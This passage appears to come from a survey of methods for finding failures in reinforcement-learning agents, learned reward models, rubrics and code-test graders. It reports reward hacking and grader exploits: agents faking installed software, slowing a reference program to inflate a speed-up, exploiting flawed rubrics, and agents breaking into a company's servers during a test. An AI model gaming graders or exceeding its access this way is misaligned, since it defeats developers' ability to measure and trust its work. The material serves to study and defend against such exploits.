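Sometimes no miss distance is available, and the only feedback for the search is whether the agent failed. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 runs and fell over about once in 110,000 runs. A search guided only by this agent's falls would have had almost no data to use.

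They therefore used records from earlier in training, when the same agent fell more often. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track.

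| Median of five agents | Car hits a wall | Humanoid falls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Saving in time | 27 times | 61 times |

They also tried a simpler historical test, which reruns the starting conditions that defeated the agent during training. On the humanoid, this test typically needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure, but one of the five agents passed every old case even though it could still fall. In driving, none of the old cases produced a failure. An agent can learn to handle particular cases and still have the underlying weakness, so a test suite of past failures becomes less informative once developers have trained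 on it.

The predictor also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate failure rates. Uesato and colleagues kept each randomly drawn starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate, so they were ten times as likely to keep a start with a predicted rate of 1 per cent as one with 0.01 per cent. They prove that the square root gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are accurate. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

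Guided estimates can help developers choose which agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 random runs, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so random testing could not distinguish between them. Using the guided estimates, Uesato and colleagues picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

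The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That is plausible for failures such as falling over or misjudging a bend, but much less so for reward hacking. In Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's traffic simulator, a predictor trained on the smaller networks might have learned which merges were difficult, but it would not have learned when blocking the ramp increases reward, because only the larger networks blocked it.

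### Other ways to search

| Method | What it searches | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Sequences of disturbances | A repeatable simulator and a probability for each disturbance | The probabilities may be wrong |
| Failure predictor | Starting conditions | Records of weaker agents | Misses failures that only strong agents have |
| Fuzzing | Altered copies of a successful run | Some way to complete the task without the agent | Tends to stay near the original run |
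| Falsification of formal requirements | Inputs over time | A requirement in mathematical form | Finds a fixed sequence that may not work on a new version |
| Learned opponents | Policies for other cars or pedestrians | Rules for the opponents, and time to train them | An opponent with too much freedom always wins |
| Regret-based environment design | Layouts and settings | An estimate of the best achievable return | May trust the reward under test |
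| Altered observations | What the agent perceives | Limits on realistic sensor errors | Tests only one source of failure |
| Perturbed recordings | The movements of real road users | Traffic data and a model of human driving | Covers only recorded places |

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program makes many altered copies of an input and checks which ones cause failures. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use it on agents that play Super Mario Bros. Their program first searches for any run that completes the level, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The points where it backs up show where a wrong move becomes fatal. The testers replay the run until it is near one of these points, then hand control to the agent and see whether it survives. A genetic algorithm also mutates and combines runs to create varied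 ones that still make good progress. The testers use these runs to put the agent in unfamiliar positions and compare its score with theirs.

To falsify a formal requirement, testers first write it in a precise language. The requirement might be, for example, that the gap to the car in front must always be at least 5 metres. A program can then compute a margin for each run, which is 2 metres if the smallest gap is 7 metres and −1 metre if it is 4 metres. The search tries to push the margin below zero, and *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning among the ways to do it.

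The search produces one fixed sequence of events, which may not work on a new version of the agent. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, illustrate this with a chase on a grid. An opponent that moves three squares up and two left traps the agent in a corner, but the same moves fail if the two start somewhere else. They instead train an opponent that reacts to the agent. Their 2023 paper, *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, shows that under certain conditions the trained opponent still works against an agent that starts nearby or moves slightly differently. Developers could then test small software updates without running a new search each time.

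An opponent needs limits, because no car can keep a safe distance if the vehicle in front is allowed to reverse down the motorway. Qin and colleagues rank traffic rules by priority and reward the opponent for causing a failure only if it has obeyed all of them.

Regret-based environment design creates environments where an agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best achievable return, is largest. Testers often estimate the best achievable return from a second agent. The method tends to avoid impossible environments because no agent can score well in them, so regret stays low. But it can miss faults in a reward if regret is calculated from that same reward. If a reward function gives a car points for circling the block and the car does so perfectly, its regret is zero. Testers would have to calculate regret with a separate measure to find this fault.

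Testers can also change what the agent perceives without changing the environment. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) do this in a strategy game. To keep the attacks realistic, they require each false observation to be a possible state of the game and to resemble a sensor error, and harmful errors to be infrequent.

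### Making recorded traffic more dangerous

Recordings of real traffic contain few dangerous moments, so much recent driving research tries to add some. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) takes a model built to plan a self-driving car's route and uses it to steer one hostile car towards the car being tested, which a different planner controls. A person chooses which car will be hostile. The other cars follow a standard formula for keeping their distance, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. The tested car can react throughout, so the danger comes from an unscripted interaction between the cars.

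Most such methods keep the recorded starting scene and change only how a driver behaves, which limits how dangerous the scenarios can be. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches the starting scene instead, by inserting vehicles where they are likely to cause trouble. *PCASim* (2026) describes two other approaches. In one, language models refine a scenario over several rounds, and in the other, a program generates tests directly from traffic rules.

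Causing a crash is fairly easy, but a crash that no driver could have avoided reveals little about the agent. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits what the hostile car can do. A model of human driving ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by likelihood, and the hostile car may use only the top 20. It uses the one that brings it closest to the tested car while still leaving that car a way to escape. A neural network trained on 300,000 simulated interactions estimates whether an escape exists.

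In the first stage of the evaluation, the tested car repeats its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate shows how dangerous the scenarios are. In the second, a driving program called DiffusionPlanner controls the car, and the solution rate shows how often it handles the scenarios successfully.

| Method, on recordings from Waymo | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT (2025) | 91.5% | 32.4% |
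| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are unavoidable and therefore invalid as tests. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a low solution rate could also mean that DiffusionPlanner drives badly in those scenarios. If a better driver could have avoided the crashes, they would be the most useful tests. DiffusionPlanner also helped produce the data for the network that evaluates escapes, so the network may favour scenarios that DiffusionPlanner can handle.

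The results also depend heavily on which moves count as realistic. SaFeR's collision rate rose from 20.3 per cent with only the ten most likely moves to 80.5 per cent with the 100 most likely, but the hostile car's speeds and accelerations then looked much less like human driving.

### Telling a reward fault from a learning fault

A search can find a failure without identifying its cause. To identify it, testers can rewind the simulation to the last moment when the agent could have avoided the failure and run a safe alternative from there. They then score both runs with the reward function. If the failure scores higher, the reward is at fault, and a better learner would fail more reliably. If the failure scores lower, the reward favours the right behaviour in this case, but the agent has not learned it.

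Knox and colleagues applied the same kind of preference test to journeys they had imagined, but here the search finds the failure and often the safe alternative too. For example, Tappler and colleagues already have a run that completes the level, and Lee and colleagues' comparison of two aircraft systems produces a matching flight in which the other system avoided the collision.

Comparing single runs can mislead when the agent takes a risk. In a hypothetical case, a parked van blocks a car's view of a pedestrian crossing, and one time in a hundred somebody steps out. The car can keep its speed or slow down.

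| Behaviour near the van | Return if nobody steps out | Return if somebody does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −500 | 4.9 |
| Slow down | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The search finds a run in which the car hits a pedestrian. The reward is at fault, because the designers want the car to slow down, but the agent has correctly learned that keeping its speed earns more on average. A tester who compared only this run's score of −500 with the 4 for slowing down would wrongly blame the learning. If a collision scored −1,000, keeping speed would average −0.1, so slowing down would earn more. If a car trained on that reward still kept its speed past the van, the learning would be at fault.

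The averages must use natural probabilities. If the search makes somebody step out in half its runs and the tester averages all the runs without weights, keeping speed scores −245 and the tester again wrongly blames the learning. Importance weights prevent this mistake by correcting for how often the search makes somebody step out.

The safe alternative must also be one the agent could have chosen with the information it had. Both aircraft systems use altitude readings in steps of 25 feet to estimate how fast another aircraft is climbing. If only a pilot who knew the exact rate could have avoided the other aircraft, the failure may not come from the reward or the learning, and the designers may need better sensors.

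The diagnosis matters because different faults need different repairs. For a learning fault, developers can train the agent longer or, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, add the failures to its training. If they raise the collision penalty instead, they may produce a car that never leaves its parking space.

A search finds only what testers have defined as a failure. A search for collisions would not have flagged the car that stopped on the ramp, because it never hit anything. Adaptive stress testing accepts any definition of failure, though, so testers with a second measure of success could look for the reward fault directly by searching for runs in which average speed rises but the average commute gets longer.

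### Should unlikely or unfair scenarios count?

Lee and colleagues favour likely failures because a search with enough freedom can make almost any system fail. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Preventing an extremely rare failure can also make ordinary performance worse. If ACAS X intervened earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, pilots would receive more unnecessary alerts.

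This approach depends on the probabilities being roughly right. The aircraft simulator left out the early warnings pilots get about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues thought sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted. A different omission could make a failure look much rarer than it is.

When testing the reward itself, testers also need to know why a scenario is rare. Pedestrians seldom step out from behind a van, and training the car probably won't change that much. Couriers had no reason to rescan a parcel, but a robot rewarded for each scan would have one. Testers should therefore consider how likely a pedestrian is to step out, but they should not dismiss an exploit because nobody has used it before.

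Tappler and colleagues leave out situations in which even a perfect agent would fail, and Cui and colleagues try not to generate them. That is reasonable if other road users created the situation. But a car may have trapped itself by following too closely, and a test that begins a second before the crash would miss that mistake. Testers should start from the last moment when the car could still have avoided the crash.

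Unavoidable crashes can also reveal faults in a reward function. One that deducts the same amount for every collision gives the car no incentive to brake once a crash is certain. Scoring one crash into a barrier at 10 km/h and another at 60 km/h would expose this fault, because both would receive the same penalty.

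## Searching a learned reward model for behaviour it wrongly prefers

While an agent is being trained, the reward model has to score whatever the agent tries, including behaviour unlike any of the model's labelled examples. Before training starts, testers can search for the behaviour that the model scores highest, then ask a person or a better judge whether it deserves those scores.

### Inventing behaviour for a person to label

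Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, made this search part of building the reward model. Their method, ReQueST, uses recordings of an environment, without rewards, to train a generative model that produces plausible starting states and a dynamics model that predicts the result of each action. Together, the two models can generate made-up trajectories.

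An optimiser adjusts an invented trajectory $\tau$ to maximise

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures whatever the search is looking for, $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the trajectory is, and $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility matters. A person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. The method retrains the reward model on the new labels and searches again. Only when the person is satisfied with the reward model does an agent use it to act.

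The reward model is a group of four neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. Each network estimates the probability of each label, and the average estimates determine the reward. In one task a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10, so a step with a 60 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe scored 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

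ReQueST runs four searches in each round.

| Search target | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour with a high score | Good behaviour with a low score |
| Low predicted reward | Harmless behaviour that scores as unsafe | Dangers with a high score |
| Disagreement between the networks | Behaviour that the labels leave unsettled | Mistakes that all four networks share |
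| Novelty | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Mistakes about familiar behaviour |

The low-reward search also adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which are usually scarce in the labelled data. Disagreement between networks is different from uncertainty within each one. If two networks give a step a 100 per cent probability of being good and two give it a 100 per cent probability of being unsafe, their disagreement is high. If all four give each label a probability of 50 per cent, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

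One test task was to cross a square map to a goal while avoiding a trap. The first labels came from a few demonstrations that started in the lower left corner and moved up and right to a nearby goal. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further up and right was even better, so the first searches for high reward went to the far corner, well past the goal. After the user labelled that corner neutral, later searches settled on the goal.

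Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that collected labels only from real runs, one using an agent that pursued the current reward and the other using random actions. Neither method's runs reached the trap, which was far from the starting point. The researchers then started the agents in the opposite corner, so they had to go round the trap to reach the goal. Agents trained with the other two methods fell into the trap 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's agent never did, and its reward model identified every unsafe state.

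The researchers designed this task as a basic check that ReQueST ought to pass, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Each invented trajectory was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, although a real agent could move only a hundredth of the map's width per step. In addition, a program supplied the labels in this task and the others.

ReQueST also did better than both alternatives in a car-racing game and at recognising handwritten digits that were missing from the training environment. But when training and testing used the same digits and the same starting corner, it did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. The search therefore seems most useful when an agent will face conditions that its training environment rarely produces.

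The most useful search varied by task. In the racing game, removing the low-reward search hurt results most, because without it the car rarely left the road. In the map task, results got worse only when the disagreement search was removed. The map task also needed implausible jumps, but in the racing game a search that was free to ignore plausibility produced images nobody could interpret.

### What happened with human labellers

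Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid workers in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty people explored the arena for 160 hours so that the method could learn to simulate it, but labelling took only ten more hours. Labellers drew a curve over each short clip to rate the behaviour from moment to moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The search produced another 200, half with high predicted reward and half with low.

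The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. Counting the workers' own accidents, the process led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning.

The search could not have fixed one fault in the labelling instructions. Labellers gave more reward the closer the agent was to an apple, so the agent would have earned the most by standing beside an apple forever. A search for high reward would have shown labellers this behaviour, and their instructions would have led them to approve it. Participants in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* made the same mistake when they rated each situation separately. Rahtz and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a bonus for eating, which the agent earned when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. That bonus would need its own test, because the predicted reward might also drop when the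 agent turned away from an apple.

### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

A language model can generate the behaviour to be tested, because it can write many answers to the same question. In best-of-n sampling, testers draw $n$ answers, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and give it to a stronger judge. They repeat this with larger values of $n$. If the selected answer's reward keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the reward model is rewarding something other than quality. The method doesn't require training an agent, so developers can test each draft of a reward model with little compute.

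Suppose one answer in 200 cites an invented study, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. The highest-scoring of $n$ sampled answers will then cite an invented study about 5 per cent of the time when $n=10$ and about 99 per cent when $n=1{,}000$.

Best-of-n will probably miss an exploit that the language model almost never writes. Training may still find it, because each update builds on the last. If slightly misleading answers earn more reward, they become more common, and the model can then reach worse ones.

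Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as the search gets stronger. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They measured the strength of the search by KL divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers differ statistically from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is

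$$K=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the improvement in the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's mistakes catch up. True quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The table gives the improvement for the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

| Answers drawn | Improvement in true quality |
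|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

A tester who tried only 10 and 1,000 answers would see quality rise from 0.83 to 0.95 and wouldn't realise that it had already peaked. Testers therefore need to try several values of $n$ in between.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, and needed much more KL divergence to reach the same quality. Developers therefore can't use the best KL divergence from a best-of-n test to decide when to stop training. The relationship between the reward model's score and the gold score is probably a better guide because it was similar for both methods, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

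The fall in quality shows that the reward models' mistakes were more than simple noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores always improves quality on average. When the noise and true quality have equal variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. For quality to fall, the mistakes must be worse among the highest-scoring answers.

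Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best quality at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between the two scores. Larger networks did worse in several of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's simulators, but two model sizes are too few to show that language models behave differently.

### How more preference data changes the curve

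Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. More data helped, but they found no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the average improvement is at most

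$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason is that $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve improves only very slowly as $M$ grows. Increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40 per cent.

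The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It suggests letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, since optimising harder than the data supports risks exploiting the reward model. But $p$ is an abstract quantity that developers can't easily measure. The proof also assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on information about the answers' quality. A search like ReQueST uses earlier labels to choose what to have labelled next, so the limit does not apply to it.

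Some training methods adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, so developers have no separate reward model to search beforehand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation happens with these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Developers who do have a separate reward model can retrain it on new human feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

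### Weak and strong graders of the same rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured exploitation using only criteria that the grader had started to credit since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three judges on a panel reject. If the grader newly credits ten equally important criteria and all three judges reject four, the rate is 40 per cent. A credit that only two judges reject does not count, so the true rate is probably higher.

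The researchers trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

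The agreement rates look better partly because they include cases where an answer plainly failed a criterion and the grader correctly marked it as failed. They were also measured on answers from before training, so they could not have shown that the weak grader would get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

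Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36 per cent), credited an answer with something it only implied or left out (35 per cent), or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim (29 per cent). Testers could therefore write trick answers that invite each mistake and try them on a new grader before training.

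A better grader did not fix faults in the rubric itself. After the model was trained on medicine with the strong grader, the panel using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is a plausible explanation for the decline, but the study shows only a correlation.

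*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and examines how training combines the rubric's criteria into one score. In a simple weighted sum, an answer can make up for a false claim by mentioning more topics. Testers could look for this fault before training by using the rubric to pick the best of many answers, then asking judges who haven't seen the rubric to compare those picks with ordinary answers.

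### Attacking a rubric directly

Language models now write many rubrics, and a second model can attack them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the question asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that the probability can't be determined from them. But a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0 per cent, because it treated the lack of trials as a zero probability. An attacker that read the rubric gave this answer and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

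Each task has a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The model writing the rubric never sees the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest answer. Attackers exploited between 8 and 26 per cent of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 per cent, but attackers exploited none of the rubrics based on the certificates.

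Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67 to 49. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks. Developers should therefore test the exact rubric they plan to use, since a good average for the model that wrote it is weak evidence about any one rubric.

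This attack is harsher than training in that the attacker reads the rubric, which a model in training usually doesn't. But the attacker writes only one answer, while a model in training can improve over thousands, so the attack is milder in that respect.

Developers can also repair a rubric once they have found its faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial search to do this before training begins. The repaired rubric needs a fresh search because fixing one exploit can leave another, as happened to the company in the delivery-robot example.

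Evaluator stress tests change details that should not affect quality, such as formatting, and check whether the score changes. The published evidence for these tests warrants caution. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* that 78.4 per cent of the runs they flagged were reward hacking, and that they caught 81.7 per cent of all hacking. They attributed these results to six detectors, some of which needed access to the true reward. The January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, attributes the same two figures to a stress test.

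### When the judge has blind spots too

Most of these tests use one model to check another, so a mistake that both make will go unnoticed. If a reward model and a judge both overrate long answers, best-of-n will choose longer answers as n grows, and both scores will rise. Even Gao and colleagues' curve shows only the point at which the smaller reward models depart from a larger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training grader with a stronger judge every 20 steps, warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

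The choice of judge can greatly change how many rubrics are counted as exploited. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the judge, the model that checked answers against the certificates. Claude Opus 5 found 15 exploited rubrics, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 34. The other two flagged every attack that Opus flagged, but all three relied on the same certificates, so they could share a mistake. People agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 38 of 40 cases, but that sample is too small to show which judge was right about the 19 attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged and Opus did not.

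A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes, and its voting rule affects both how many bad answers it catches and how many good ones it rejects. Suppose three judges each spot 80 per cent of bad answers and wrongly reject 5 per cent of good ones, independently. If all three must reject an answer, the panel catches only 51 per cent of bad answers but almost never rejects a good one. If one rejection is enough, it catches 99 per cent but also flags 14 per cent of good answers. The unanimous rule suits a researcher who wants a cautious estimate of exploitation. Before a launch, it makes more sense to have a person review every answer that any judge rejects.

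People should also check some answers that no judge rejected, in case the judges all missed the same faults. If they check 300 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of these answers are bad. They should check the highest-scoring answers separately, since training will make those more common.

Human checks work only if people can recognise bad behaviour. Reddy and colleagues doubt that a user could meaningfully judge how an agent manages a public transport system over a long period. More time or a larger panel may not help if everyone sees the same incomplete information. The certificates in *ImpossibleRubrics* help because they give the checker information that the rubric's author lacks, but they can be wrong. An early certificate about vitamin D accepted a confident "no" as honest, though the evidence was too weak to support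 either a yes or a no. A checker can get extra information about code by running it.

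## Attacking the graders of coding tasks before training on them

When an agent trains on programming, the reward usually comes from running its code. The agent gets a project and a description of a fault, known as an issue, and submits a set of changes called a patch. A grader then runs a suite of tests, each of which feeds the code an input and compares the output with the expected one. If the patched code turns input $x_i$ into $p(x_i)$ and the expected output is $y_i$, the reward is

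$$R(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every test } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Reward models and rubrics depend on somebody's opinion of an answer, while tests check what the code does, but only on the inputs somebody chose. Suppose a shop should charge £3 postage on orders under £50 and nothing on larger ones, and its two tests try orders of £20 and £80. A patch that charges postage only on orders of exactly £20 passes both tests and earns full reward. So does a patch that mistakenly sets the threshold at £70. Training reinforces both patches as strongly as the correct one.

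An agent can also find the answer instead of working it out, or interfere with the grader. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that searched a project's version history and found information about its future state. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

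### How many tasks have a loophole

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 command-line agent tasks from five collections. They told three leading models to pass each task's grader without doing the task, and did not show them the grader's code. The models passed 4,848 times. Another model judged 75 per cent of these runs to be exploits and the rest to be honest solutions. The exploits covered 323 tasks, or 16 per cent of the total.

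People checked the first 49 tasks with an exploit and found no false alarms. Even if those 49 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same number of exploits but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 per cent. All of the increase comes from collections that share tasks with each other, so a different way of removing duplicates may explain it.

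Many tasks had several loopholes. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. In some runs, the agent passed by faking the installed software, in others by faking the running program, and in others by replacing the tool that reports the resolutions. Closing any one of these loopholes would have left the other two open.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues therefore automated the cycle of repairs with three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer studies the exploit and edits a copy of the grader to reject it. The solver then attempts the task honestly. If its solution passes the edited grader, the edit stays and the next round begins. Otherwise the edit is discarded, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

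The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row within a round, or after ten rounds. Without the solver, the fixer could stop every exploit by writing a grader that rejects everything.

Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it doesn't solve. This filter is sensible because they would otherwise have no honest solution to protect, but it excludes the hardest tasks, where agents tend to hack more often.

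An agent in training usually cannot read the grader's code, but Zhong and colleagues let their hacker read it in most rounds so that a fairly weak model could find faults that a stronger one might discover by guessing. On one task in KernelBench, a collection of tasks that reward agents for writing fast programs for graphics chips, the grader divided a reference program's running time by the agent's. A hacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program and earned a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without the code found this exploit.

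Fixers can also share repairs, which helps when many tasks use the same grading code. The final grader for KernelBench's first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

### Attack rates before and after

The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then attacked the repaired graders without seeing the code. In some attacks, they received a hint describing an exploit that others had published.

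| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds, with hints | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds, no hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds, with hints | 44% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds, no hints | 61% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grader accepts Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

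The KernelBench results look almost perfect, but they come from a single task, although all 100 tasks share its grader. The grader also needed a further repair after the loop had finished, because it rejected every honest attempt by both models. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference program that never used the standard way of submitting custom code for graphics chips. The check therefore did not detect that the fixer had blocked this method along with the exploits.

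The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and told it to relax the grader. This worked on the final version. The version from the fifth round had looked secure because it rejected every solution. When they relaxed it in the same way, Gemini's success rate without hints rose from 0 to 61 per cent.

The results were more modest on Terminal Bench, where a language model did act as the solver on 77 varied command-line tasks. The hints were based on eight exploits that people had invented. All eight worked less often after the repairs, but the most effective still succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts.

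The Terminal Bench graders also accepted 11 percentage points fewer honest attempts. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the model's internal calculations with a reference, which blocked exploits but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula. The solver had checked only that some honest solution still passed.

Better tests cannot fix every task. One task required the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but the grader could not inspect the disk beneath the simulated computer, so it could not tell secure destruction from ordinary deletion.

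### Separating the grader from the agent

In many tasks, the grader runs on the same simulated computer that the agent has been using, so the agent can alter the tools the tests depend on. Before repairing anything, Zeng and colleagues moved the grading to a separate computer, which receives only listed output files and runs the tests on them. The loop can then repair the list of files as well as the tests.

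Besides the solver's fresh attempt, they added two checks on honest work. A reviewer model rejects repairs that change what the task requires, and the grader must still accept a stored set of earlier honest solutions. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed a new one because the list omitted a file that the new solution needed. The fixer corrected the list and kept the new defences.

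GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table gives the results per attempt for Claude Opus 5, the most successful of three stronger attackers.

| Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | After separation | After 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit succeeds, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Exploit succeeds, with hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Exploit succeeds, grader's code shown | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
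| Honest attempt succeeds | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

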